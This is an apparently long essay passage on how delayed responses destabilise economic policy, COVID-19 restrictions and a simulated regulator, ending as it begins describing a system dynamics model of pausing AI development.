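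One reply to Friedman is that a government can base its policy on a forecast of the economy at the time the policy will take effect. A good forecast brings the correlation closer to −1. It also helps the government choose the size of its response, because a forecaster who allows for the forecast's limits will predict smaller deviations than those that occur. If forecasts explain 36 percent of the variance of the disturbances and have no systematic bias, a policy that offsets exactly the forecast amount has a correlation of −0.6 and a relative size of 0.6, the values in the best row of the table above.

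This assumes that the government knows what its own policy will do. Friedman thought the lags were variable as well as long. If a policy takes six months to work on one occasion and two years on another, forecasting the economy cannot remove the errors this adds. Forecasters also start from old data. As a Chicago Booth article on federal spending puts it, policymakers know only where the economy was last month or last quarter.

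Friedman preferred fixed rules, and in 1948 he proposed that public spending should not vary with the business cycle. He still expected the economy to receive some correction. If tax rates and benefit rules stay the same, a slump automatically reduces what people pay in tax and increases what they receive in benefits, so the government runs a deficit without anyone deciding to. He found that the scheme would tend to offset fluctuations as well as avoid adding to them. Chatelain and Ralf, who trace the history of feedback in economic policy, describe the scheme as leaving stabilisation to the private sector's own correcting feedback loops.

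Taxes and benefits that adjust automatically avoid most of the time that governments spend noticing a problem, agreeing on a response and deciding to act, so the response is early as well as restrained. Supporters of active policy wanted the same speed, and in the 1960s some of them tried to get the US president standby authority to make temporary tax changes, but Congress refused to grant it.

The case for fixed rules is much weaker where the problem grows by itself. Friedman's condition compares a policy with doing nothing, and assumes that the economy fluctuates around some average without intervention. That comparison is sensible for a mild recession but poor for an epidemic, which can keep growing if left alone. As a disturbance grows, σd grows with it, and the accuracy that a policy of any given size needs falls towards zero.

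### People who act before the policy does

People change their behaviour when they expect a policy, whereas water in a pipe does not react before the bather turns the tap. These anticipatory changes undermined much of the stabilisation policy that economists recommended in the 1960s.

In 1958 Phillips reported that over nearly a century British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists took this relationship, the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Humphrey (1986) describes how the relationship started to break down once policymakers tried to use it, as Friedman had predicted. According to Essential Scholars (2022), extra inflation lowers unemployment only until people come to expect it, because until then they mistakenly accept jobs that they would otherwise have refused. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment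 rose together.

The economist Robert Lucas made the point general in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. A model estimated from past data describes how people behaved under past policies. When the policy changes, people's expectations change, and the relationships in the model may change too. The critique also applies to the equations for delay, because b and τ are estimates of how people responded under earlier policies. A government can re-estimate its model after each change and choose a new policy, but the new policy changes behaviour again, and in some models this never settles down.

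Expectations can shorten a delay or make it worse. If people believe that a central bank will raise interest rates next year, lenders charge more for long loans today, and the policy starts to work before the bank acts. But if a government announces a sales tax increase for next year, shoppers may buy early and push demand up when the government wants it lower. A company that expects a ban may likewise hurry to sell as much as it can. Announcing a correction early helps when the best way for people to prepare for it also moves the economy in the intended direction.

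Phillips's machine did not model forward-looking behaviour, although Scobie thinks an unpublished note of 1972 may have anticipated Lucas. Gresham College's *Fine Tuning Out of Control* describes how economists then stopped treating monetary policy as a control problem, as Phillips had, and began treating it as a game between the central bank, the government and a public of varying shrewdness. Bueno considers the change premature, because physical lags in production remain even when people's expectations improve. Bueno notes that falling investment in inventories accounted for 59 percent of the drop in output in the US recession of 1990–91.

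The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of a new policy's effects, but a weaker reason for inaction. If expectations matter as much as the critique implies, a predictable response has an advantage over both improvised intervention and doing nothing, because people can adjust to it in advance.

### What central banks do now

Central banks have settled on an approach between Phillips's and Friedman's. Since New Zealand adopted a formal inflation target in 1990, many countries have told their central banks to keep inflation near a published figure and let them set interest rates. Committees meet every few weeks, so the delay in deciding is very short. Because a change in interest rates can take a year or two to have its full effect on prices, they base their decisions on forecast inflation and usually change rates in small steps. Their decisions still resemble Phillips's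 three responses closely enough that Shepherd, Munoz Torres and Saridakis estimate them in those terms for Britain, the United States and the European Union in *Monetary Policy Rules with PID Control Features*.

Gentle steps still have to add up to a strong response. If inflation rises by 2 points and the bank raises interest rates by only 1, borrowing becomes cheaper after allowing for inflation, so people borrow and spend more and inflation rises further. Most economists therefore think interest rates eventually have to rise by more than inflation. The removal equation has the same requirement, since the response has to be stronger than the growth.

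The banks manage this with mediocre forecasts. Scobie cites studies in which Phillips curve models could hardly beat a forecast that inflation would stay at its recent level, although newer work with better measures finds a stronger relationship. Successful policy may be part of the difficulty, because if a central bank offsets most of the pressure on prices, the data will show little connection between that pressure and inflation, even though the connection is real.

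During the inflation of 2021 to 2023, the US Federal Reserve kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when prices were already almost 8 percent higher than a year earlier. It then raised the rate by 5.25 percentage points in 16 months, its fastest increase in four decades. Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022 and had fallen to 3 percent by June 2023, while unemployment stayed below 4 percent.

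Advocates of early action can say that the Federal Reserve waited too long and then had to move abruptly. By Friedman's argument, such a late and forceful correction should have caused a recession, but none came in that period. Some of the inflation came from supply problems that were fading anyway, so the bank may have had less to correct than it seemed. People also kept expecting inflation to return to roughly its normal level in the long run. Three decades of fairly predictable policy had probably given the bank more room to be late than a new regulator would have.

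## Epidemic restrictions: late response to exponential growth

An unchecked epidemic, unlike a recession, can double every few days until too few people are left to infect. COVID-19 is the best-measured case of societies responding late to this kind of growth. Researchers have estimated how long each step of the response took, and many governments tightened and relaxed their restrictions several times within two years.

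### From infection to visible effect

Every signal a government can watch reflects infections from some time ago, and signals of more serious illness lag further behind. Imperial College London's *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (March 2020), usually known as Report 9, assumed that symptoms appear about five days after infection. Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, used British patient records to estimate how long the later steps take. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, estimated the reporting delay by fitting a model to the outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK.

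| Interval | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | 5 days | Report 9 |
| Infection to hospital admission | 8 to 10 days | Ward and Johnsen |
| Infection to death | 17 to 25 days | Ward and Johnsen |
| Deciding on restrictions and putting them in place | 2 to 4 days | Casella |
| Start of lockdown to the peak in reported new cases | 9 to 12 days | Casella |
| Start of restrictions to a visible effect on hospital cases | 2 to 3 weeks | Report 9 |

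Some of these delays were longest early in the epidemic, when they mattered most. *Ten months of temporal variation in the clinical journey of hospitalised patients* found that patients who fell ill in the first week of March 2020 typically waited nine days before going to hospital, while those who fell ill a month later waited three.

A lockdown reduces new infections almost immediately, whereas a ban on CFCs takes decades to restore the ozone layer. Most of the delay in an epidemic is the time it takes to detect changes in infections, which occurs both before the government acts and before it can see the result.

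Suppose infections double every 3 days, close to Casella's estimates for the start of all four outbreaks. An infection takes 9 days to appear in the reports, and the government acts 3 days after reported cases reach 1,000 a day. For simplicity, assume that every infection is eventually reported.

| Day | Event | New infections per day | Reported cases per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports reach the trigger | 8,000 | 1,000 |
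| 3 | Restrictions begin and infections start to fall | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 12 | Reports peak | Falling | 16,000 |

Reported cases grow 16-fold in the twelve days between the trigger and the first visible effect. The restrictions are already working for the last nine of those days, but reported cases keep doubling. A government that overlooks this delay may tighten again unnecessarily, like the Beer Game players who reordered beer that was already on its way. To keep the peak at 1,000 reported cases a day, it would have to act at about 60 a day, when the epidemic still looks small.

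Hospitals face a second delay because patients can stay ill for about a month, so active cases keep rising after new cases peak. Casella calculates that active cases in Italy peaked at 8 times their level at the start of lockdown, and in France at 10 times. About 4 percent of active cases in Italy needed intensive care. At that rate, 100 intensive-care beds are enough for 2,500 active cases, but an Italian-style lockdown would have to start at about 310 active cases to keep the peak within that limit.

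### Switching restrictions on and off

The Imperial modellers simulated people in homes, schools and workplaces across Great Britain and the United States. With no restrictions and no change in behaviour, which they considered unlikely, they estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. They thought a vaccine might take 18 months or more, so they tested restrictions that could switch on and off in the meantime.

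Social distancing and the closure of schools and universities begin when hospitals diagnose more than a set number of new intensive-care cases in a week, and end when the weekly number falls below a lower threshold. Sick people isolate and their households quarantine throughout. In the illustrated run, restrictions begin above 100 cases a week and end below 50. Infections rebound each time restrictions end, so distancing and closures have to return, and they are in force about two-thirds of the time.

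The table shows how the trigger affects the results over two years. Each infected person initially infects 2.4 others on average (the reproduction number). Restrictions end when weekly cases drop to a quarter of the trigger.

| Weekly intensive-care cases that trigger restrictions | Deaths | Peak intensive-care beds | Time under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
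| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 300 | 34,000 | 4,000 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

Lowering the trigger from 400 to 60 prevents more than three-quarters of the deaths and adds only 7 percentage points to the time under restrictions. The time changes little because infections have to fall as far as they rose over each cycle. If they double every 6 days without restrictions and halve every 12 days with them, each day of growth requires two days of restrictions, so restrictions are in force two-thirds of the time, whatever the trigger or the delay. In the simulation, time under restrictions is slightly lower with high triggers, probably because more people catch the disease and become immune.

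Longer delays make the waves larger. With the same rates of growth and decline and an 18-day delay, infections reach 8 times the trigger level before they start to fall. If restrictions end at a quarter of the trigger level, each cycle lasts about 17 weeks. Halving the delay lowers the peak to 2.8 times the trigger level and shortens the cycle to 11 weeks.

This strong argument for early action assumes that restrictions can return whenever infections do. The modellers also tested restrictions that lasted three months and then ended permanently. Isolating cases and social distancing reduced peak demand for intensive-care beds by 53 percent if the policy began after 100 intensive-care cases, and by 75 percent if it began after 3,000. The early start left more people susceptible when the restrictions ended, so the epidemic came back larger. A government that can impose restrictions only once,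 for a short period, may therefore do better to wait.

### When people respond to deaths

People also change their behaviour without waiting for orders. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled a population of 10 million that reduces contact when daily deaths are high and resumes it when they are low. The model divides transmission by

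1 + (δ/δc)^k

Here δ is the number of deaths per day, δc is the number at which people cut transmission in half, and k is how sharply they respond. The epidemic stops growing when this brings the reproduction number down from its initial value, R₀, to 1. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, that happens at

δ = δc·(R₀ − 1)^(1/k)

If R₀ is 3, δc is 50 and k is 2, deaths level off at about 71 a day. They can stay near that level for a long time because when deaths fall, people relax and infections pick up again. *Memory Effects in Disease Modelling Through Kernel Estimates with Oscillatory Time History* (2025) uses similar feedback to explain why reproduction numbers in many countries stayed close to 1, a pattern that ordinary epidemic models can reproduce only with finely tuned settings.

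Weitz and colleagues then added a hospital stay before death, averaging between 7 and 28 days. Longer stays produced larger swings around the plateau, because people were responding to older infections.

The model did less well against data on deaths and movement from 17 US states. In the model, people become more cautious until deaths peak. In nearly all the states, people were already moving around more before the peak. Weitz and colleagues reproduced this pattern by adding fatigue, which makes people return to normal activity as total deaths accumulate. But people who followed case counts would also have relaxed before deaths peaked, because deaths lag behind cases. The data are good evidence against the assumption that people simply respond to deaths, but they do not establish that fatigue made people relax early.

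### How precisely a government can steer

Casella compares two strategies. Suppression imposes restrictions strong enough to bring the reproduction number below 1 and keeps them in place. Mitigation lets the epidemic continue along a planned path that hospitals can cope with, and adjusts restrictions whenever cases depart from that path. The UK government pursued mitigation until 16 March 2020.

Suppression can work despite a long delay if it is strong enough and starts early enough, because infections then decline without further adjustment. Mitigation needs continual correction, which Casella finds is reliable only if the total delay is less than about 0.225 doubling times, roughly half of what Åström and Murray's rule allows. With a delay of 9 to 12 days, the epidemic would have to take at least 40 to 53 days to double, but just before the lockdowns it was doubling every 4 to 6 days. Casella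 concludes that mitigation is likely to be difficult or impossible with a reproduction number above about 1.1, or 1.2 if governments could halve the delay. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) also finds that restrictions based on delayed data become unstable when the delay is too long compared with the time people remain infectious.

Casella's limit may be too strict for some purposes. It concerns the gap between planned and actual cases, which grows as the epidemic grows. As a percentage of the plan, the gap does not grow on its own, because restrictions and infections both change case numbers by a factor rather than a fixed amount. A government that can accept a steady percentage error has more leeway than the limit suggests.

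The same property changes what acting gently can achieve. Let I be the number of infections, g their growth rate without restrictions, and u the amount by which restrictions reduce that rate:

I'(t) = [g − u(t)]·I(t)

Restrictions slow growth, as crowding does in Hutchinson's equation, whereas the weed crew removes a set amount. Now let y be the natural logarithm of infections relative to the level at which restrictions begin, so that y increases by 0.69 with each doubling. If the government tightens restrictions in proportion to an old value of y, then

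y'(t) = g − b·y(t−τ)

Near the level where growth stops, the model reduces to the shower equation, with the same thresholds for bτ, so a gentle enough response is again stable. But infections level off at e^(g/b) times the level at which restrictions begin, so a gentler response allows a larger epidemic.

| Doubling time, with a 12-day delay | Lowest plateau at which swings die away | Lowest plateau with no swings at all |
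|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.8 times the starting level | About 1,900 times |
| 12 days | 1.6 times | 6.6 times |

Gradual restrictions therefore cannot control an epidemic that doubles every three days unless they begin when there are very few cases. They become practical once stronger measures have slowed the growth.

Epidemics are also unusual in that infections can fall quickly. If the reproduction number stays below 1, infections halve repeatedly, and a government that acted too late can bring them back to a low level within months. Infections can therefore overshoot and oscillate without the lasting damage that overgrazing does to land. But the people who died during the overshoot are a permanent loss, so a society that values lives cannot treat its first attempt as a low-stakes experiment.

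### Two late responses in England

On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to limit contact, and on 23 March it imposed a lockdown. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles et al., 2021) reconstructed the epidemic in England and estimated what would have happened if the lockdown had started at another time.

| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in the first wave | 95 percent range |
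|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | – |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Each week of delay in imposing a lockdown roughly doubles or triples the number of deaths. At one doubling every 3 days, infections would have grown fivefold in a week. Casella estimates that growth slowed after the advice of 16 March to one doubling every 5.8 days, which implies a factor of 2.3 per week. Milder measures that took effect immediately therefore seem to have greatly reduced the number of additional deaths caused by waiting for a lockdown.

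An earlier lockdown might also have been shorter, because there would have been fewer infections to bring down. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* calculates that acting a week earlier could have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 to 35 days.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives a similar estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths and describes the response as "too little, too late". According to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, the Inquiry does not suggest that the death toll for the whole pandemic would have been lower. Knock and colleagues note that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune, but that earlier measures in the autumn could have prevented this. Postponing infections also had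 lasting value because vaccination began in December 2020.

In the autumn, the government had much better information. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Inquiry, says in her statement on the *Module 2 Report* that testing had improved and that all four UK governments had ample warning. Knock and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number had risen above 1 throughout England by mid-August. The government limited gatherings to six people on 14 September and added local restrictions on 14 October, but neither measure brought the reproduction number below 1 in most regions. The second lockdown began on 5 November, about twelve weeks after growth resumed. The earlier restrictions failed mainly because they were too weak, which a shorter reporting delay would not have fixed.

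The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that a short lockdown in late September or early October could have shortened the November lockdown and might have prevented it. Wales received advice to tighten restrictions on 5 October but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures. Its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

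Report 9 correctly predicted that infections would rebound when restrictions ended. Its least realistic assumption was that governments would follow a trigger automatically. England had the information it needed in September, but no agreed threshold that would have triggered a lockdown.

### What caused the waves

Delayed restrictions make an epidemic wave larger, but another wave starts only if something restarts the growth, which in 2020 was often the lifting of restrictions. *Oscillation in the SIRS model* (2025) attributes the early waves to this cause but argues that later ones came from the disease itself. Harvey, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological waves*, compared countries up to May 2021 and found that those that imposed restrictions early tended to have fewer waves and fewer deaths in those waves. This fits the delay explanation, although countries that acted early may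 have differed in other ways.

People may also have tired of restrictions. *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves* (Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal, 2020) reached that conclusion from a model of how societies responded to case numbers. *Pandemic risk-related behaviour change in England from June 2020 to March 2022*, a survey of more than two million people, found that protective behaviour closely followed government policy for most of the period. In February and March 2022, people became less careful even though infections reached the highest level the survey had recorded. Fatigue is one possible reason, but vaccines had also made infection less dangerous by then.

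The seasons changed how much restriction was needed. *Seasonal variation in SARS-CoV-2 transmission in temperate climates*, which covers 143 European regions, estimates that the reproduction number was about 42 percent lower in midsummer than in midwinter, with a wide uncertainty range of 25 to 53 percent. At the central estimate, behaviour that held the number at 0.8 in July would have let it rise to almost 1.4 in January. *Inferring Seasonal Modulation of Early SARS-CoV-2 Transmissibility* points out that the effect of the season is hard to isolate because interventions, behaviour, immunity and the virus all changed together. Even so, part of Europe's second wave would probably have come without any fatigue or change in policy.

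New variants explain some of the later growth. Alpha spread rapidly in late 2020, and Omicron caused a very large wave a year later. But variants seem to have affected the size of waves more than their timing. *Seasonal forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity* (Rubin, Bushman and colleagues, 2026) found two rhythms in US cases from 2020 to 2023, one roughly annual and one of about four to six months. The annual rhythm was stronger where winters were colder, and even the first Omicron wave barely disturbed the pattern. In the paper's model, immunity that drops sharply within about half a year is enough to produce several waves a year.

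Rubin and colleagues also found that people's movements explained less than 3 percent of the differences between counties in the strength of annual cycles. This result is weak evidence about whether late responses caused the shorter waves. Loss of immunity is an unlikely cause of England's second wave because, according to Knock and colleagues, only 8 to 22 percent of people had ever been infected by December 2020, depending on the region. Policy, behaviour and the season better explain the waves of 2020, while immunity and variants matter more for later waves.

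Case numbers alone cannot show exactly how much each cause contributed. Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence*, fitted four models to weekly cases in New York City from June to December 2020. Restarting the model at each of three waves reduced its typical error by 49 percent. Adding a delayed behavioural response reduced the remaining error by 23 percent but hardly changed a second measure that also accounts for uncertainty.

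A fast-spreading virus with an early public reaction can produce much the same case numbers as a slower virus with a later reaction, so Barboza and colleagues could estimate the delay only with low precision. As with Nicholson's blowflies, the delay τ is hard to infer from the shape of the waves, and anyone who needs to know it has to measure its parts directly.

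## A simulated regulator that acts on old information

People and companies can learn how their regulator works and exploit its delay. If inspections depend on last year's accident figures, a company can cut corners after a good year. Itkin, an independent researcher, built a model of this kind of behaviour to test whether a regulator's delay could by itself make a steady population oscillate.

### Gains, penalties and an old reading

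The model is a single equation:

x'(t) = x(t)·[1 − x(t)]·[a − C·p(x(t−Δ))]

Here x is the share of the population that breaks a rule, which Itkin calls radical behaviour. The gain from breaking the rule is a, the loss from being punished is C, and the probability of punishment is p. The regulator sets p according to the share of rule-breakers a time Δ earlier, so Δ corresponds to τ in the earlier equations. Rule-breaking spreads when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, C·p, and declines when the gain is smaller. The factor x(1 − x) comes from models of imitation. When nearly everyone behaves alike, few people meet anyone different to copy, so the share changes slowly.

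The probability of punishment follows an S-shaped curve:

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x_c)))

The threshold x_c is the share of rule-breakers at which p is one half, and k is the sharpness of the response. A regulator with a high k switches abruptly from tolerance to punishment, while one with a low k tightens gradually.

The population is at rest when the expected penalty equals the gain, so the resting share x* satisfies p(x*) = a/C. The delay does not appear in this condition. *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025) likewise finds, in a related model, that delay changes the stability of the resting points but not their location. Making the regulator faster therefore does not change the amount of rule-breaking at rest, but it can keep that amount steady.

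### The critical delay

Close to x*, the equation becomes the shower equation, with a response strength of

b = k·a·x*·(1 − x*)·(1 − a/C)

As before, swings stop dying away when the response strength times the delay reaches π/2. The critical delay is therefore

Δc = π/[2k·a·x*·(1 − x*)·(1 − a/C)]

A sharper response lowers the critical delay because it turns the same small rise in rule-breaking into a larger rise in punishment. If that punishment arrives late, it pushes the share further past its resting point.

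Suppose the gain is 0.1 per week, the penalty is 0.2 per week and the threshold is 30 percent. Without punishment, the ratio of rule-breakers to compliers would double about every seven weeks. Because the penalty is twice the gain, the resting share is 30 percent no matter how sharp the response is.

| Sharpness k | Chance of punishment when 20 percent break the rule | When 40 percent do | Critical delay |
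|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 62% | 30 weeks |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 15 weeks |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | 7.5 weeks |

Raising the penalty has a much smaller effect on stability. With k = 10, doubling the penalty cuts the resting share from 30 to 19 percent and shortens the critical delay only from 15 weeks to 13.6. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent cuts the resting share to 10 percent and lengthens the critical delay to 35 weeks. With so few rule-breakers to copy, the share changes slowly enough for a regulator with delayed information to keep up. The regulator can therefore act early and still avoid swings, as long as it is willing to punish occasional offenders before there is a visible problem.

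### Why the swings stay bounded

Beyond the critical delay, the swings grow only to a limited size. The share of rule-breakers must stay between 0 and 1, and it changes slowly near either end. The probability of punishment also cannot exceed 1, so the correction is proportionally weaker for a large excess of rule-breaking than for a small one.

Itkin also proves that the swings begin small just above Δc and widen gradually as the delay increases. This holds for every S-curve of this form that gives a resting share between 0 and 1. It rules out a sudden jump to large swings at Δc, which might have continued even after the regulator became faster again. The proof only covers delays close to Δc. In Itkin's numerical solutions at 1.5 times Δc, a sharp response produces swings between almost no rule-breaking and almost total rule-breaking.

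The swings do not change the average probability of punishment, although a regulator with a long delay punishes at worse times than a prompt one. Dividing the equation by x(1 − x) shows that the logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate a − C·p. Over a full cycle that logarithm returns to its starting value, so p must average a/C, the same as at rest.

### Three kinds of agent

Itkin then replaced the equation with a simulation of 240 agents in six loosely connected groups of 40. At each step an agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Bolder behaviour brings a larger reward, especially when the agent's neighbours are active too, but also a harsher punishment if the agent is punished. The regulator averages the activity of the whole population, giving more weight to the most visible agents. It then uses an old value of this average to set the risk of punishment.

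The simulation compares three kinds of agent:

- Fixed agents choose at random and are radical 8 percent of the time, whatever the regulator does.
- Reactive agents follow a simple rule based on the old average, their neighbours' activity and whether the regulator has just punished them. They have no other memory.
- Learning agents keep a running estimate of how well each action pays in each situation, and usually choose the best one.

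Each combination of agent and delay ran 50 times, for 500 steps each time. Itkin calls a run "runaway" if the radical share exceeds 40 percent at any point in its second half. The term exaggerates what happened, since the average radical share over that half never exceeded 30 percent.

| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
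| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

The zeros for fixed agents follow from the design, because these agents do not respond to the regulator and so its delay cannot affect them. If each of 240 agents is radical 8 percent of the time, the radical share typically varies by about 2 percentage points and has practically no chance of reaching 40 percent.

The reactive agents provide the clearest evidence that delay alone can cause swings. Without delay, every run was stable. With a delay of two steps, 90 percent still were, but at three steps 62 percent ran away. When the old average is low, the reactive agents all become bolder at the same time. When the punishment arrives later, they all retreat and the average falls again.

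Without a delay, only about 42 percent of the learning agents' runs were stable, and about half oscillated without crossing the 40 percent line. As the delay grew, their results worsened steadily, though less abruptly than those of the reactive agents.

Itkin concludes that reacting to old signals is the danger, and that learning helps because the agents remember past punishment. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of memory. The learning agents move each estimate only a tenth of the way towards their latest experience, and they choose at random 8 percent of the time. Both features weaken their reaction to the regulator, which would reduce the swings even if memory did not help. Itkin also tested only one reactive rule and acknowledges that others might be more or less sensitive to delay.

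The ranking of the three kinds is more reliable than the percentages. It held on a more densely connected network, where 27 percent of reactive runs ran away with no delay. It also held when Itkin changed the cutoff for a runaway, although raising the cutoff from 40 to 50 percent lowered the reactive agents' runaway rate at a delay of 20 from 96 to 64 percent.

### Sharp and gradual responses

With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, the share of runaway runs rose from 16 percent at a sharpness of 3 to 64 percent at a sharpness of 40. Much of the increase came between 7 and 10, where the share rose from 28 to 52 percent. Increasing sharpness beyond 10 made little difference. Itkin recommends gradual responses over sharp thresholds, but 30 percent of runs were still unstable at the gentlest setting.

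Itkin describes the choice as a dilemma, because sharp responses are decisive but fragile and gradual ones are resilient but slow. In the single equation, the cost of a gradual response depends on the size of the penalty. The resting share is

x* = x_c + (1/k)·ln[a/(C − a)]

If the penalty is less than twice the gain, the logarithm is positive, and a gradual response leaves more rule-breaking than a sharp one. In the example above, a penalty of only 0.125 per week would give a resting share of 37 percent with a sharpness of 20 and 58 percent with a sharpness of 5. If the penalty is more than twice the gain, a gradual response leaves less rule-breaking, because it already punishes a fair number of offenders below the threshold. A regulator that wants to respond gradually therefore needs substantial penalties.

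### A regulator that learns

In a smaller experiment, Itkin let both the regulator and the agents learn. The regulator could choose among six levels of force from 0 to 2.5, and its goal was to keep radical behaviour low without using much force. Its information about the population was six steps old.

| Regulator | Stable | Swinging | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant force | 36% | 32% | 32% |
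| Learning | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The learning regulator had 10 runaway runs out of 50, compared with 16 for the constant regulator. This difference could be chance, and Itkin presents it as exploratory. The constant regulator used a force of 1 throughout, so any real improvement might come from the learning regulator's option to use more force.

The learning regulator decided from the old average and the radical share alone, with no record of its own recent decisions. Like the Beer Game players who forgot the beer on order, it ignored measures already on their way. A regulator that counted them could do better with the same delay, so Itkin is too pessimistic in suggesting that turning runaway into smaller swings "may be the realistic ceiling" for any regulator that shares the delay.

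### What the simulation leaves out

The agents cannot communicate, coordinate or plan against the regulator, and they have only three actions. The regulator watches a single average, although real institutions often have several sources of information. Itkin notes that the sharp threshold in the equation becomes a gradual loss of stability in most of the simulations, because random choices, moderate behaviour and separate groups keep the agents from all moving together. A real regulator near the threshold might see slowly worsening swings and mistake them for normal variation.

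The regulator in these experiments sees accurate but old information. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) adds a classifier that sometimes mistakes useful activity for dangerous activity and vice versa. Delay makes the population swing, while classification errors lead the regulator to punish the wrong agents, including the few who connect different groups. Speeding up the regulator does not fix these errors, and swings can still occur when it is more accurate. Itkin also cites a 2025 simulation by Truong and colleagues in which removing illegal content had almost no benefit once the delay exceeded about two weeks.

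### Models in which delay does no harm

Delay does not always destabilise a population like this one. Itkin cites a 2012 paper by the economist Ryota Iijima, who found a class of discrete-time models in which a mixed population stays stable however long the delay is.

Whether a delay causes oscillation can depend on small differences in a model's assumptions. Alboszta and Miękisz compare two versions of the same game in *Stability of evolutionarily stable strategies in discrete replicator dynamics with time delay*. In one, players imitate strategies that did well some time ago, and long delays make the population oscillate. In the other, new players are born to parents who played some time ago, and the population is stable at any delay.

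The share of information that is late also matters. Iijima's earlier paper, *Heterogeneous information lags and evolutionary stability* (2011), considers games in which players do best by choosing differently from others. A small chance of receiving old information can stabilise such a game, but a large chance can destabilise it. Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, study an equation much like Itkin's. As with Hutchinson's equation, the population is stable at any delay if at most half of the feedback is late. If 60 percent is late, the longest delay at which it remains stable is 3.3 times as long as when all the feedback is late.

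How a regulator introduces changes also affects stability. *Same Mean Lag, Different Stability* (Omelchenko, 2026) compares continuous changes with periodic batches that have the same average lag. In an example with three strategies, swings died away under continuous changes and grew under periodic ones. Many regulators revise their rules in scheduled rounds, so judging them by their average delay alone may make them look more stable than they are.

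### How far this applies to AI developers

The model suits conduct that a developer can change from one release to the next, such as how long to test a system or how closely to monitor its use. A company that relaxes these checks after a quiet year and tightens them after a scandal resembles a reactive agent. The simulation assumes this behaviour, so it cannot show whether AI companies actually behave this way. There are also only a few leading developers, so a regulator could examine each one directly instead of waiting for an average to rise. The many businesses that build products on these developers' systems are closer to Itkin's population.

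Other decisions respond slowly or not at all. A company that has committed several years of spending to data centres will not change its plans each time enforcement tightens. In that respect it resembles a fixed agent, so the regulator has little short-term influence over it.

The larger difference is that everything in the model is reversible. When the delayed punishment arrives, the share of rule-breakers falls, and the earlier peak has no lasting effect. In practice, a developer that skipped safety tests last year can run them this year, but it cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Harm from irreversible conduct accumulates with every wave, even if the swings stay bounded. The height of the first peak then matters more than whether later swings die away, which strengthens the case for a low threshold.

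## A system dynamics model of pausing AI

Itkin's regulator punishes automatically once it detects enough rule-breaking, but a real government acts on AI only after people notice a harm, voters care about it and politicians pass a law, often against lobbying from companies. In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (June 2026), WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues modelled how AI development leads to regulation through these steps, and how regulation then affects development.

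Will Petillo led the project at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme that ran from January to April 2026. The original plan was to map the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development, to help the campaign group PauseAI and its allies with their strategy. The treaty was a target for working out which feedback loops would have to exist before countries could coordinate, and the plan did not assume that it was the best measure.

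### From capability to regulation

The model has three layers. The reality layer contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. The perception layer contains present harms and the risk of future ones. The response layer is political, with activists, worried citizens and industry all trying to influence domestic and international rules. Those rules then slow development in the reality layer, which closes the feedback loop.

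Four processes connect the layers:

- Capability builds on itself, because better AI gives researchers better tools and attracts investment.
- Safety research also benefits from better AI, which provides tools and more advanced systems to study. But the same advances make the systems it has to control more powerful.
- More capable AI imposes costs on society now and makes a future loss of control more likely. Both increase public grievance, which leads to regulation that limits capability.
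- Activists speed up the conversion of harm into regulation, and companies with a stake in AI obstruct it.

The third process is the correcting loop that could produce a pause, but a reinforcing loop works against it. As AI grows, the economy comes to depend on it, the industry has more money to lobby against a pause, and growth continues. Waiting therefore lets capability keep growing and also reduces the response strength, b.

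The team measures everything on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that point. The common scale simplifies the arithmetic but makes growth rates hard to interpret. A rise in capability from 0.1 to 0.2 is one doubling. If capability were measured by the square of that number, the same rise would be from 0.01 to 0.04, which is two doublings. The delay that a correcting loop can tolerate depends on how many doublings occur during that delay, so the tolerable delay depends partly on the choice of scale.

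### Losses multiply and delays add

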